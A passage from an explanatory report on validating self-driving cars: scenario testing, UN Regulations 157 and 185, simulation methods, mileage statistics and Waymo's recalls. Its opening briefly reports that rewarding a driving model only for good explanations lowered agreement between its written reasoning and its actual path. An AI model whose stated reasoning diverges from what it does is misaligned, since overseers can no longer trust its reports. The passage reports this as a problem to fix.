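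Training can make this worse. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a similar remedy, in which a separate critic model rewards faithful reasoning.

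Agreement between a model's written reasoning and its planned path is useful, partly because a mismatch could serve as a warning. If the text calls for a stop but the path continues, the car has a reason to slow down that no class score would have provided. But the text and path can agree and both be wrong, as when a model writes "the road is clear" and accelerates while a trailer is crossing ahead.

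### Use on public roads

NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 has driven a test car in a city, taking 99 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. This shows that such a model can run fast enough in a real car, but not how often it misreads something rare. Anderson (October 2026) reported in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* that Mercedes-Benz was adopting NVIDIA's Drive AGX platform to help it reach Level 4. That does not necessarily mean a model that reasons in language will drive the cars.

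*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the step in which the model writes out its reasoning as the main source of delay. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for use in cars. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to produce a path, during which a car at 70 mph travels five to six metres.

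To save computation, the new model writes an explanation only for scenes it classifies as needing one. That is sensible on an empty motorway, but the model may classify a scene as routine when it contains a strange object with familiar features, and so skip the reasoning meant to help with such objects.

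## Scenario-based testing and the rules that require it

NVIDIA's 75 simulated scenes are enough to compare two versions of a driving model, but an authority deciding whether a car may go on sale needs a more systematic set of situations and a rule for passing. Carmakers used to validate driver-assistance systems by driving many test kilometres. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes this as uneconomic for higher levels of automation and proposes that engineers choose situations deliberately, vary them, and document how they derived each one.

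### One cut-in at three levels

In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the automated car's lane a short way ahead. Menzel and colleagues describe such a scenario at three levels. The functional scenario is written in words so that safety experts can discuss it, such as "on a straight, dry motorway, a slower car moves from the left lane into the automated car's lane". The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. Engineers can add the probability of each value, or conditions that link the parameters, such as requiring the other car to be slower. The concrete scenario takes one value from each range.

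| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60–130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40–120 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car's front wheel enters the lane | 5–60 m | 12 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.3–2 m/s | 1 m/s |

These ranges are examples, and a developer would normally take them from recorded traffic. A simulator or test track can run only the concrete scenario, which becomes a test case when someone adds pass and fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

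Four numbers leave out a good deal, such as whether the other car brakes as it crosses or hesitates on the lane marking. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix only attributes like these four numbers from those that fix every vehicle's whole trajectory. The difference matters in practice because the choice of parameters can change simulated outcomes, as de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* when they compared recorded scenarios with simplified versions.

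### When the car must avoid the crash

In the concrete scenario, the automated car closes on the other at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, and would hit it after 1.44 seconds. Whether it must be able to avoid the crash depends on a formula in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's input. The car must avoid a collision if

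time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. The clock starts when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Braking at 6 m/s² uses up *v*²/12 metres of the gap before the speeds match, and dividing that by *v* gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds leave time for the system to react. Here the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres, so the car must avoid the crash at 12 metres but not at 7. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

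The regulation also gives two models of a "competent and careful human driver" as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The first driver notices the cut-in when the other car strays 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car 1.8 metres, this driver needs a gap of about 10.1 metres to avoid the crash. The formula is slightly stricter than this model, because at a gap of 9 metres it requires the automated car to avoid a crash that the model driver would have.

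The second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. Both models are imperfect substitutes for human drivers. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, one model crashed in three cases where the human driver had not, while the other generally braked much earlier than the human drivers did. A car that only had to match the model that crashed could pass the test and still have crashes that ordinary drivers avoid.

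### On the test track

Developers can simulate a large part of the logical scenario to find where the car begins to fail, then run physical tests near that boundary. Under the United Nations text, simulation cannot replace the required track and road tests, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator agrees with physical results.

On the track, a soft dummy car on a moving platform can cut in front of the test car without endangering anyone. The approval authority chooses the speeds and gaps. It must include any "difficult" cases, in which the test car has to brake harder than 5 m/s², and any in which braking at 7.6 m/s² would not prevent a crash. When the crash can't be prevented, the test car must not switch off or unreasonably change how it responds. Uber's software in Tempe would have had difficulty meeting that rule, because it braked up to its limits only when this could prevent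 a collision.

One test checks for false alarms. The car drives towards something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, and must not brake harder than 5 m/s², so a manufacturer cannot pass by making its car brake hard for everything.

These tests use real sensors, so they can reveal perception errors, but only for a few kinds of object. The standard targets are cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and a blocked lane. An authority may add faded lane markings, a driver going the wrong way or an object that is hard to detect, but it can add only the cases its staff think of.

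The list omits a trailer crossing the road because the regulation allows these systems to operate only on roads where no traffic can cross, pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, and a physical barrier separates the two directions. The NTSB recommended this kind of restriction after the Williston crash.

### From PEGASUS to Regulation 185

Much of this method comes from PEGASUS, which the German economics ministry funded from 2016 to 2019. In it, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked out how to show that an automated motorway system is safe enough. They turned recorded traffic and crash data into logical scenarios and used the three scenario levels as a common vocabulary. A successor project, VVM, addressed automation at Level 4 and at Level 5, where a vehicle would need no driver anywhere.

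Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021, according to UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. At first it allowed automated lane keeping systems to drive at no more than 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h for cars that can also change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. The critical scenarios in its annex all concern the behaviour of other traffic: cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and a car ahead that swerves away to reveal something stationary.

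ISO 34502, a voluntary standard from 2022, covers a broader range of motorway scenarios. Developers who follow it have to consider what other drivers might do, as well as disturbances to perception, such as glare or a hidden vehicle, and disturbances to the car's own motion, such as a slippery road.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two separate agreements. The older agreement allows a vehicle made in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. Its version of the rules is UN Regulation 185, which a UN official expects to take effect in January 2027.

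The new rules depend less on set tests than Regulation 157 does. A co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass and fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the benchmark is still a competent and careful human driver.

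Authorities will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They will also judge whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix concludes in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that manufacturers must document how they measured this coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, but its reading of the regulation seems right.

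This approach suits a robotaxi better than a fixed list of tests, since no list could represent a whole city. But an assessor has to notice what is missing from the manufacturer's own analysis. People can also disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable". For example, Waymo called the combination of vehicles in Phoenix exceptionally rare, yet tow trucks pull vehicles along city streets every day.

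Some details of the rules were still unsettled in early December 2026. A guidance document was due to go before the UN's working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A follow-up group planned to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

China, which belongs only to the newer agreement, has drafted its own mandatory standard, which is going through approval. The draft supplements the global rules with standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). The United States helped draft the global rules, but the vote in Geneva did not by itself change what Waymo or Tesla must do. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA acts mainly through recalls.

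### Hazards that nobody has listed

Regulation 157 requires its auditors to know ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when no part has failed. An example is a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a white trailer. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead slows gently, and tests show that the system copes | Low sun blinds the cameras, and the developer knows it |
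| Unknown | A horse and cart that nobody tested, which the system would pass safely | A pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned, before December 2023 |

For known unsafe scenarios, the manufacturer can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Phoenix collisions made the towed pickup a known unsafe scenario, which Waymo's update presumably made safe.

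The standard requires the manufacturer to search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for example by running long road tests, varying simulations at random and seeking out unusual conditions. The manufacturer must set a target for the remaining risk in advance and give evidence that the system meets it. After launch, it must watch for hazards that the search missed.

This demand is realistic but hard to check. If a search finds no new hazards, there may be few left, or the search may keep covering the same situations. Road testing avoids that bias, but showing that a fatal error is rare takes an enormous number of miles. Menzel and colleagues doubt in a footnote that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles. If they are right, some unknown hazards will always remain when a car goes on sale.

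### 244 million cut-ins

Even a single known scenario can be too large to test fully. To the four parameters of the cut-in, an engineer might add the curve of the road, the lane width, the road's grip, the light, the rain, the type of vehicle cutting in, how hard it brakes, and the distance to the car behind. With five values for each of the 12 parameters, the number of concrete scenarios is

5¹² = 244,140,625

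Testing all 244 million or so parameter combinations on a track, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,600 years. If a simulation takes ten seconds, one computer would need 77 years, but 10,000 computers would need less than three days. Large developers can manage that for one logical scenario. Adding four more parameters with five values each would multiply the number of combinations by 625, to about 153 billion, and the same 10,000 computers would need almost five years.

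Five values may also be too few. Five evenly spaced gaps from 5 to 60 metres are 5, 18.75, 32.5, 46.25 and 60 metres. At the speeds in the example, the formula does not require the car to avoid a crash at 5 metres, and a crash at 18.75 metres is easy to avoid. A fault that appears only between 9 and 15 metres would not show up in any of the 244 million tests.

Menzel and colleagues point to methods for choosing values more selectively. Engineers can group values that should produce the same behaviour and test one from each group, or concentrate on values near a boundary, such as 8.7 metres here. They can also test every pair of values from different parameters together at least once, which takes only about 50 tests for 12 parameters with five values each.

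Testing pairs of parameter values works well if two parameters are enough to trigger a fault, but Cruise's collision with the articulated bus needed at least three conditions. Three parameters with five values each have 125 combinations, and 50 tests can cover at most 50 of them.

Menzel and colleagues also note that engineers can't use these methods to determine how much coverage is enough. A coverage percentage would not settle the question because it counts only the listed parameters, so tests could cover every combination of all 12 and still not include a towed vehicle.

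### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo has used scenario tests for years alongside driving on public roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes several such programmes, including one for emergencies in which another road user suddenly creates a conflict. The scenarios come from human crash records, Waymo's own driving and its engineers' judgement about the places where it operates.

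To pass, the system has to compare well with a simulated human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is a stricter standard than the average motorist. For each group of similar scenarios, Waymo compares the number of collisions and the number likely to injure someone.

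The model driver's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long a situation takes to go from ordinary to clearly dangerous. It is short when a pedestrian leaps out and long when a car drifts slowly across the lane. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, which is much like choosing a human driver with faster reactions. Making response time depend on ramp-up time is more realistic than using fixed delays, as Regulation 157's first model does, because people take longer to react to danger that builds up gradually.

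Waymo reported in 2022 that it had simulated 16 reconstructed fatal crashes with its system driving the vehicle that had to react. The system prevented 12, and the NIEON driver prevented 10. The result is encouraging, but a difference of two crashes could easily be chance, and Waymo ran the comparison itself.

The programme also tests only how a vehicle responds to conflicts that someone else starts. The pickup in Phoenix did nothing sudden, so a collection of emergencies caused by other people might well contain no similar case.

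### More danger per simulated mile

Dangerous events are rare in simulated traffic, as they are in real traffic. Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously at critical moments, then corrected the results so the estimated crash rate still applied to normal traffic.

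The correction is called importance sampling. If an event has probability *p* in normal traffic and *q* in the simulator, each crash that follows from it counts as *p*/*q* of a crash. Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters on the road and once in ten in the simulator. Each resulting crash then counts as one ten-thousandth. If 1,000 simulated encounters include 100 such cut-ins and five of them end in a crash, the estimated rate is

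5 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.0000005

or one crash in two million encounters. Seeing five crashes in normal simulated traffic would take about ten million encounters, so the method is 10,000 times faster here.

The difficult part is learning when the other vehicles should make dangerous maneuvers. Nearly all of the thousands of moments in a drive have no effect on whether a crash occurs, and in ordinary reinforcement learning they obscure the few that do. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so they call the method "dense".

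Researchers tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual vehicles whose normal behaviour was based on records of human driving. They report that their method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic would.

The large speed-up applies only to dangerous versions of things the traffic model already contains. If the model includes no towed vehicles, *p* is zero for them and so is their share of the estimated crash rate, however long the simulation runs. The car's software also received the virtual vehicles as data instead of detecting them with cameras and lidar, so the method tested how the car responds to traffic but not whether it perceives traffic correctly.

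### When the simulator supplies the object list

Many simulators pass the position, speed and class of every object straight to the planner. This saves computation because the simulator doesn't have to generate images or laser echoes, but it gives the planner a perfect object list that no real perception system could produce.

Such a test would have missed several of the errors behind the crashes described earlier. The simulator would have labeled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, so Uber's software would never have discarded her tracking history. The trailer in Williston would have been on the list of objects, and the car would have braked. The Cruise fault depended on the front section of the bus disappearing from view, but a simulator that does not model occlusion would have kept listing both sections.

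The Phoenix error, by contrast, was a mistake in prediction. Testing with a correct object list could have exposed it, but only if the test included a towed pickup and moved it correctly. If a simulator moved every towed vehicle like an ordinary trailer, the pickup would have swung into line behind the truck, and the software's prediction might have been correct in the simulation.

Developers can add artificial errors to the list, for example by deleting 10% of detections at random. This helps somewhat, but real errors are rarely spread so evenly. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of missing a vehicle in 30 frames in a row is 10⁻³⁰, so a simulation will never produce such a failure. To reproduce a lasting failure like the one in Williston, engineers have to write a rule that crossing trailers go undetected. They can only write that rule if they already know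 about the fault, so they don't need the simulation to find it.

### Generated sensor data and replays

A test can simulate what the sensors receive and run the perception system on that input, so perception errors can appear without anyone writing them into the scenario. Waymo's collision avoidance tests do this, using simulations built from recorded or simulated sensor data.

Until recently, engineers had to build a 3D model of each strange object by hand or reconstruct the scene from a recording. Generative models remove much of that work. In 2025 the British developer Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras around a car. Waymo's World Model generates lidar data as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, by altering the car's route, or by rearranging the road and traffic. Waymo's examples include a tornado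 and an elephant.

The World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It can therefore draw on footage of things no Waymo car has encountered, much as some driving models draw on internet data.

A generated elephant is useful only if the detector reacts to it as it would to a real one. An image that looks right to a person may still produce different features in the network than a real photo would. The detector might then fail because of a flaw in the image, or succeed because the generated elephant is unusually clear and typical. Similarly, a method tested on the Fishyscapes benchmark did well on pasted objects but badly on real ones.

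Developers can check this by generating copies of real recordings and comparing the detector's mistakes on both. Similar average scores would not be enough, because the purpose is to find rare errors. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement. A June 2026 regulatory proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulator they use.

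The motion in a generated scene can also be wrong. Ordinary videos show many towed vehicles following straight behind a truck and very few staying diagonal. A model trained on them, when prompted for a pickup towed backwards, might generate one that follows straight behind the truck, without the diagonal angle that caused the collisions.

Generative models make it easy to test an idea, but someone has to think of the scenario and ask for it. Random prompts can produce combinations that no engineer would have chosen, though most of these will be irrelevant or impossible on a real road. Fleet recordings of near misses, by contrast, contain real sensor data and include details that nobody would have thought to make a parameter.

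A replay starts as one concrete scenario, and passing it shows only that the new software handles that encounter. Engineers have to widen it into a logical scenario. For the pickup, they might vary the angle of the wheels, the speed of the tow truck and the lane from which the car approaches. Someone would have to add a motorcycle or a boat on the same truck separately.

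## Counting the long tail: test miles and Waymo's recalls

Adding scenarios one at a time doesn't tell a developer how many dangerous ones are still missing. A car that drives far enough on public roads will eventually meet whatever hazards they contain, but a fleet has to drive a very long distance just to measure its average safety, and it can drive that far and still have met only a small share of the rare hazards.

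### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They started from the rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles that the United States recorded in 2013. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

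P(no deaths) = exp(−*λn*)

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers could still go a long way without a death by luck. To rule out luck with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive so far that this probability falls to 0.05:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

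The figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Meeting these requirements would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026, which is roughly 4 million a week in between. At that pace it would have passed 275 million in June 2026 and reached about 370 million by early December. But those miles include two crashes in which someone died, so even 370 million is not enough. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In Tempe that September, a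 motorcyclist died after hitting the back of a Waymo.

Waymo's count includes crashes in which someone else ran into the Waymo, just as RAND's human rate includes deaths from such crashes. A fair comparison that removed them from Waymo's record would also have to remove them from the human one, which would lower *λ* and lengthen the required distance.

The calculation also assumes that *λ* is constant, but Waymo's software has changed many times since the first of those miles. A new release can be safer than the old one or, like Cruise's January 2023 update, introduce a new fault. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate. Accelerated simulation can add more miles, but it only tests for dangers already in its traffic model.

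### Ten frequent hazards or 100,000 rare ones

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that the distance driven can matter less than how the danger is spread across hazards. Suppose one imaginary fleet mishandles ten hazards and meets each once per million miles, while another mishandles 100,000 hazards and meets each once per 10 billion miles. Both fleets would encounter a hazard they mishandle ten times per million miles.

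Each fleet now drives 10 million miles, and its engineers permanently fix every hazard it meets. If a fleet meets a hazard at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability that it has not met that hazard after *n* miles is exp(−*rn*). This probability is 0.000045 for the frequent hazards, where *rn* is 10, and 0.999 for the rare ones, where *rn* is 0.001.

| | Ten frequent hazards | 100,000 rare hazards |
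|---|---|---|
| Encounters in 10 million miles, without fixes | 100 | 100 |
| Different hazards met | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the danger removed | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Encounters per million miles afterwards | 0.0005 | 9.99 |

The second fleet's engineers have fixed ten times as many faults, but their cars are barely safer. The fleet would have to drive 6.9 billion miles to halve the danger.

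A real fleet would have hazards of both sorts. A fleet with both sets would start with 20 encounters per million miles and be down to about ten after 10 million miles, but would then hardly improve. Extrapolating from the early progress would greatly overestimate the later progress. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its rare events together make up much of the total. Koopman argues that if hazards are distributed like this, fixing faults as they appear can stop producing much improvement.

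The weakest assumption is that each fix removes only one hazard. A network retrained on a towed pickup may also do better with a towed van. If every fix removed a family of 100 related hazards, the 100,000 would behave like 1,000 hazards met once per 100 million miles. Ten million miles would then remove about 10% of the danger and 100 million miles about 63%. A car can also handle many things it has never met by slowing down or steering around them, and those shouldn't be counted among the 100,000. The heaviness of the tail therefore depends on the software as well as the roads, and has to be measured.

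### Estimating what nobody has met

A formula from the 1950s gives a way to do this without a list of the missing hazards. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German ciphers during the war. If engineers have recorded *N* events, and *N*₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

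For example, if a fleet has had 60 incidents and nine kinds of incident have happened just once, about 9/60, or 15%, of further incidents should be of kinds nobody has recorded.

The number of kinds of hazard a fleet has met exactly once, *N*₁, can be used to estimate how often it will meet kinds it has never met. In *n* miles, a fleet should meet a hazard of rate *r* per mile exactly once with probability *rn* × exp(−*rn*). The sum of these probabilities over all hazards is the expected *N*₁. The expected rate at which the fleet will meet hazards it has so far missed is the sum of *r* × exp(−*rn*), which equals the expected *N*₁ divided by *n*. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many hazards there are or how common each one is.

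In Koopman's example, the fleet with ten frequent hazards would have met each about ten times, so *N*₁ would almost certainly be zero. The other fleet would also have had about 100 encounters, but nearly all with different hazards, so its estimate would be close to 100%. The same number of incidents can lead to opposite conclusions about the hazards not yet seen.

The method requires that encounters are independent, conditions stay the same, and people agree on what counts as one kind of encounter. It also treats a scratched bumper and a fatal crash alike. All of these cause problems when the method is applied to Waymo's recall filings, which describe what its driverless cars encountered on public roads and how they failed.

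### A utility pole and chains across the road

Waymo's first recall concerned the towed pickup. Its second followed a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision needed four conditions:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
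- The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not explain the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car can drive through a plastic bag instead of braking for it. The car had detected the pole and may well have labelled it correctly, but its software treated the pole as safe to hit. Neither a better object detector nor a calibrated class score would have prevented this confident error.

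A fleet also finds combinations of conditions that a test team would miss. If each of the four conditions held for one pole in 100, independently of the others, all four would hold for one pole in 100 million. A single car passing 1,000 poles a day would take about 270 years to meet such a pole, while the 672 cars in the recall would together take about five months.

Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard edges to the map. The map change helps only with mapped poles, while the software change should help with unmapped ones too. All the cars had both changes by 6 June, and none of Waymo's later recalls concerns a pole, so the fix seems to have worked.

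NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with barriers such as chains and gates between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded, so only some were perception failures, and the filing does not give the number. A chain across a driveway is hard for sensors to detect because most laser beams pass above or below it, and the camera image shows the open driveway behind it.

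Waymo's engineers already knew about the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. They released the decisive update that November and had installed it in all 1,212 cars by 26 December. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car had the new version. The company claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but not that it ended them. No later recall concerns barriers of this kind.

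### Water that the car had noticed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

The car slowed in response to a possible danger, so this was not a confident error, but the response was too weak. Slowing is sensible for a puddle, but the surface of the water reveals little about its depth, so the software had to determine how much risk to take without a reliable way to tell a puddle from deep water. Better anomaly detection would not have helped, since the car had already detected the hazard.

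As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. On 11 May, NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe a final remedy. Traffic Technology Today reports that the April flood followed an earlier incident on 4 April, when another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water.

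It is harder to judge whether the restrictions worked. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists floods, construction zones and stopped school buses as problems for which Waymo announced a quick fix and then had further incidents. But it gives dates only for the construction zones, and the filings support its account of those.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Within six months its cars had driven into closed construction zones 13 times. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, after passing signs that the ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated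 an open lane from a closed one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a typical confident error. In others it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", so a car might leave its lane to avoid a hazard and enter a closed lane. The filing does not give the number of cases for each cause.

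The events of April and May also show how a fix can be too narrow. The April measures included better handling of closures that authorities had planned in advance, but in May the cars had to react to cones on the road itself. Even with a list of planned closures showing where to expect cones, a car still has to interpret the cones it encounters, because road crews may start late, move a lane or respond to an emergency.

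Waymo had not finished a remedy when it filed its recall with NHTSA on 17 June. An amended filing of 2 July describes the software update that followed. The update improved the cars' ability to recognise construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might be inside one. Separately, Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all cars capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

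The remedy did not work for long. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the filing for a new recall, 26E086, which lists eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. None of these 11 incidents led to a collision or an injury.

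The day after the three entries, a Waymo came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time but staying behind the police because it was the obvious thing to do. The Waymo tried to overtake, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

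California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide on 18 November and filed the recall the next day. It still had no software fix by the end of the month, so the ban and its own suspension were the only safeguards.

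The new recall refers to closed lanes and the June recall to construction zones, but the difference is mostly in the wording. The June update may have prevented some entries, but nobody outside the company can estimate how many without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerned how Waymo's cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

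Apparently the car had recognised the signal, but treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view. A human driver would assume that an order to stop still applied when a lorry passed in front of the person who gave it. In the 2023 bus collision, Cruise's software had made the opposite mistake by relying too much on a part of the bus that it could no longer detect. A rule to always remember hidden things, or to always forget them quickly, will be wrong in one of these cases, so the software needs to estimate how long each kind of information remains valid.

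Waymo finished this update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. One month without a reported repeat is too short to show that the fix works, especially because the combination may be rare.

### Do the recalls fit the heavy-tail argument?

Some of Waymo's recalls fit the idea of a long tail well. The utility pole case required four conditions at once, and the officer case required the officer to disappear at the wrong moment. Engineers could hardly have listed every such combination, and each came to light through a collision. The towed pickup is another example.

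The freeway closures fit Koopman's argument about the tail less well. Fleets meet construction zones far more often than once in 10 billion miles, and Waymo's cars entered them repeatedly after the company knew about the problem. In Koopman's example, engineers permanently fix every hazard the first time the fleet meets it, but here Waymo had difficulty fixing a hazard it already knew about. A fleet can therefore stop improving even if it has met every kind of hazard, and Koopman's criticism of quick fixes is separate from his argument about the tail.

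Part of the disagreement comes from how finely one divides hazards, because almost any hazard is rare when described in enough detail. "Construction zone" is a single frequent hazard on a list of ten. But a closed ramp with a sign, a row of cones beside an open lane and a crew that has just moved its barrier look different to a perception system, and a fix for one may not cover the others.

The Good–Turing estimate depends heavily on this choice. Waymo's filings and the reports on them describe 45 events besides those involving school buses: two collisions with the pickup, one with a pole, 16 with chains and gates, one flood, 24 freeway closures and one collision involving an officer. If these count as six kinds, three occurred only once, so the estimate is 3/45, or about 7%. Adding the flood of 4 April, which the filing omits, lowers it to 2/46, or about 4%.

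Counting recalls instead of events gives a very different estimate. Waymo has filed eight recalls, including one for passing stopped school buses. If the two freeway recalls count as one kind, each of the other six is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is 6/8, or 75%.

The lower figure is probably too low. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, but they ran similar software and may have done so at the same few sites, so these events were hardly independent. The higher figure is based on eight filings and is little more than a guess. Waymo could make a better estimate from its own records, which presumably include near misses and interventions as well as collisions. It would be useful to know whether new kinds of events make up a smaller share of those records as the miles add up.

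### Waymo's record against human drivers

The strongest counterargument is that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. If the long tail were as dangerous as the recalls suggest, it should show up in the number of people hurt.

In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police records from the areas where Waymo operates and excluded freeway crashes.

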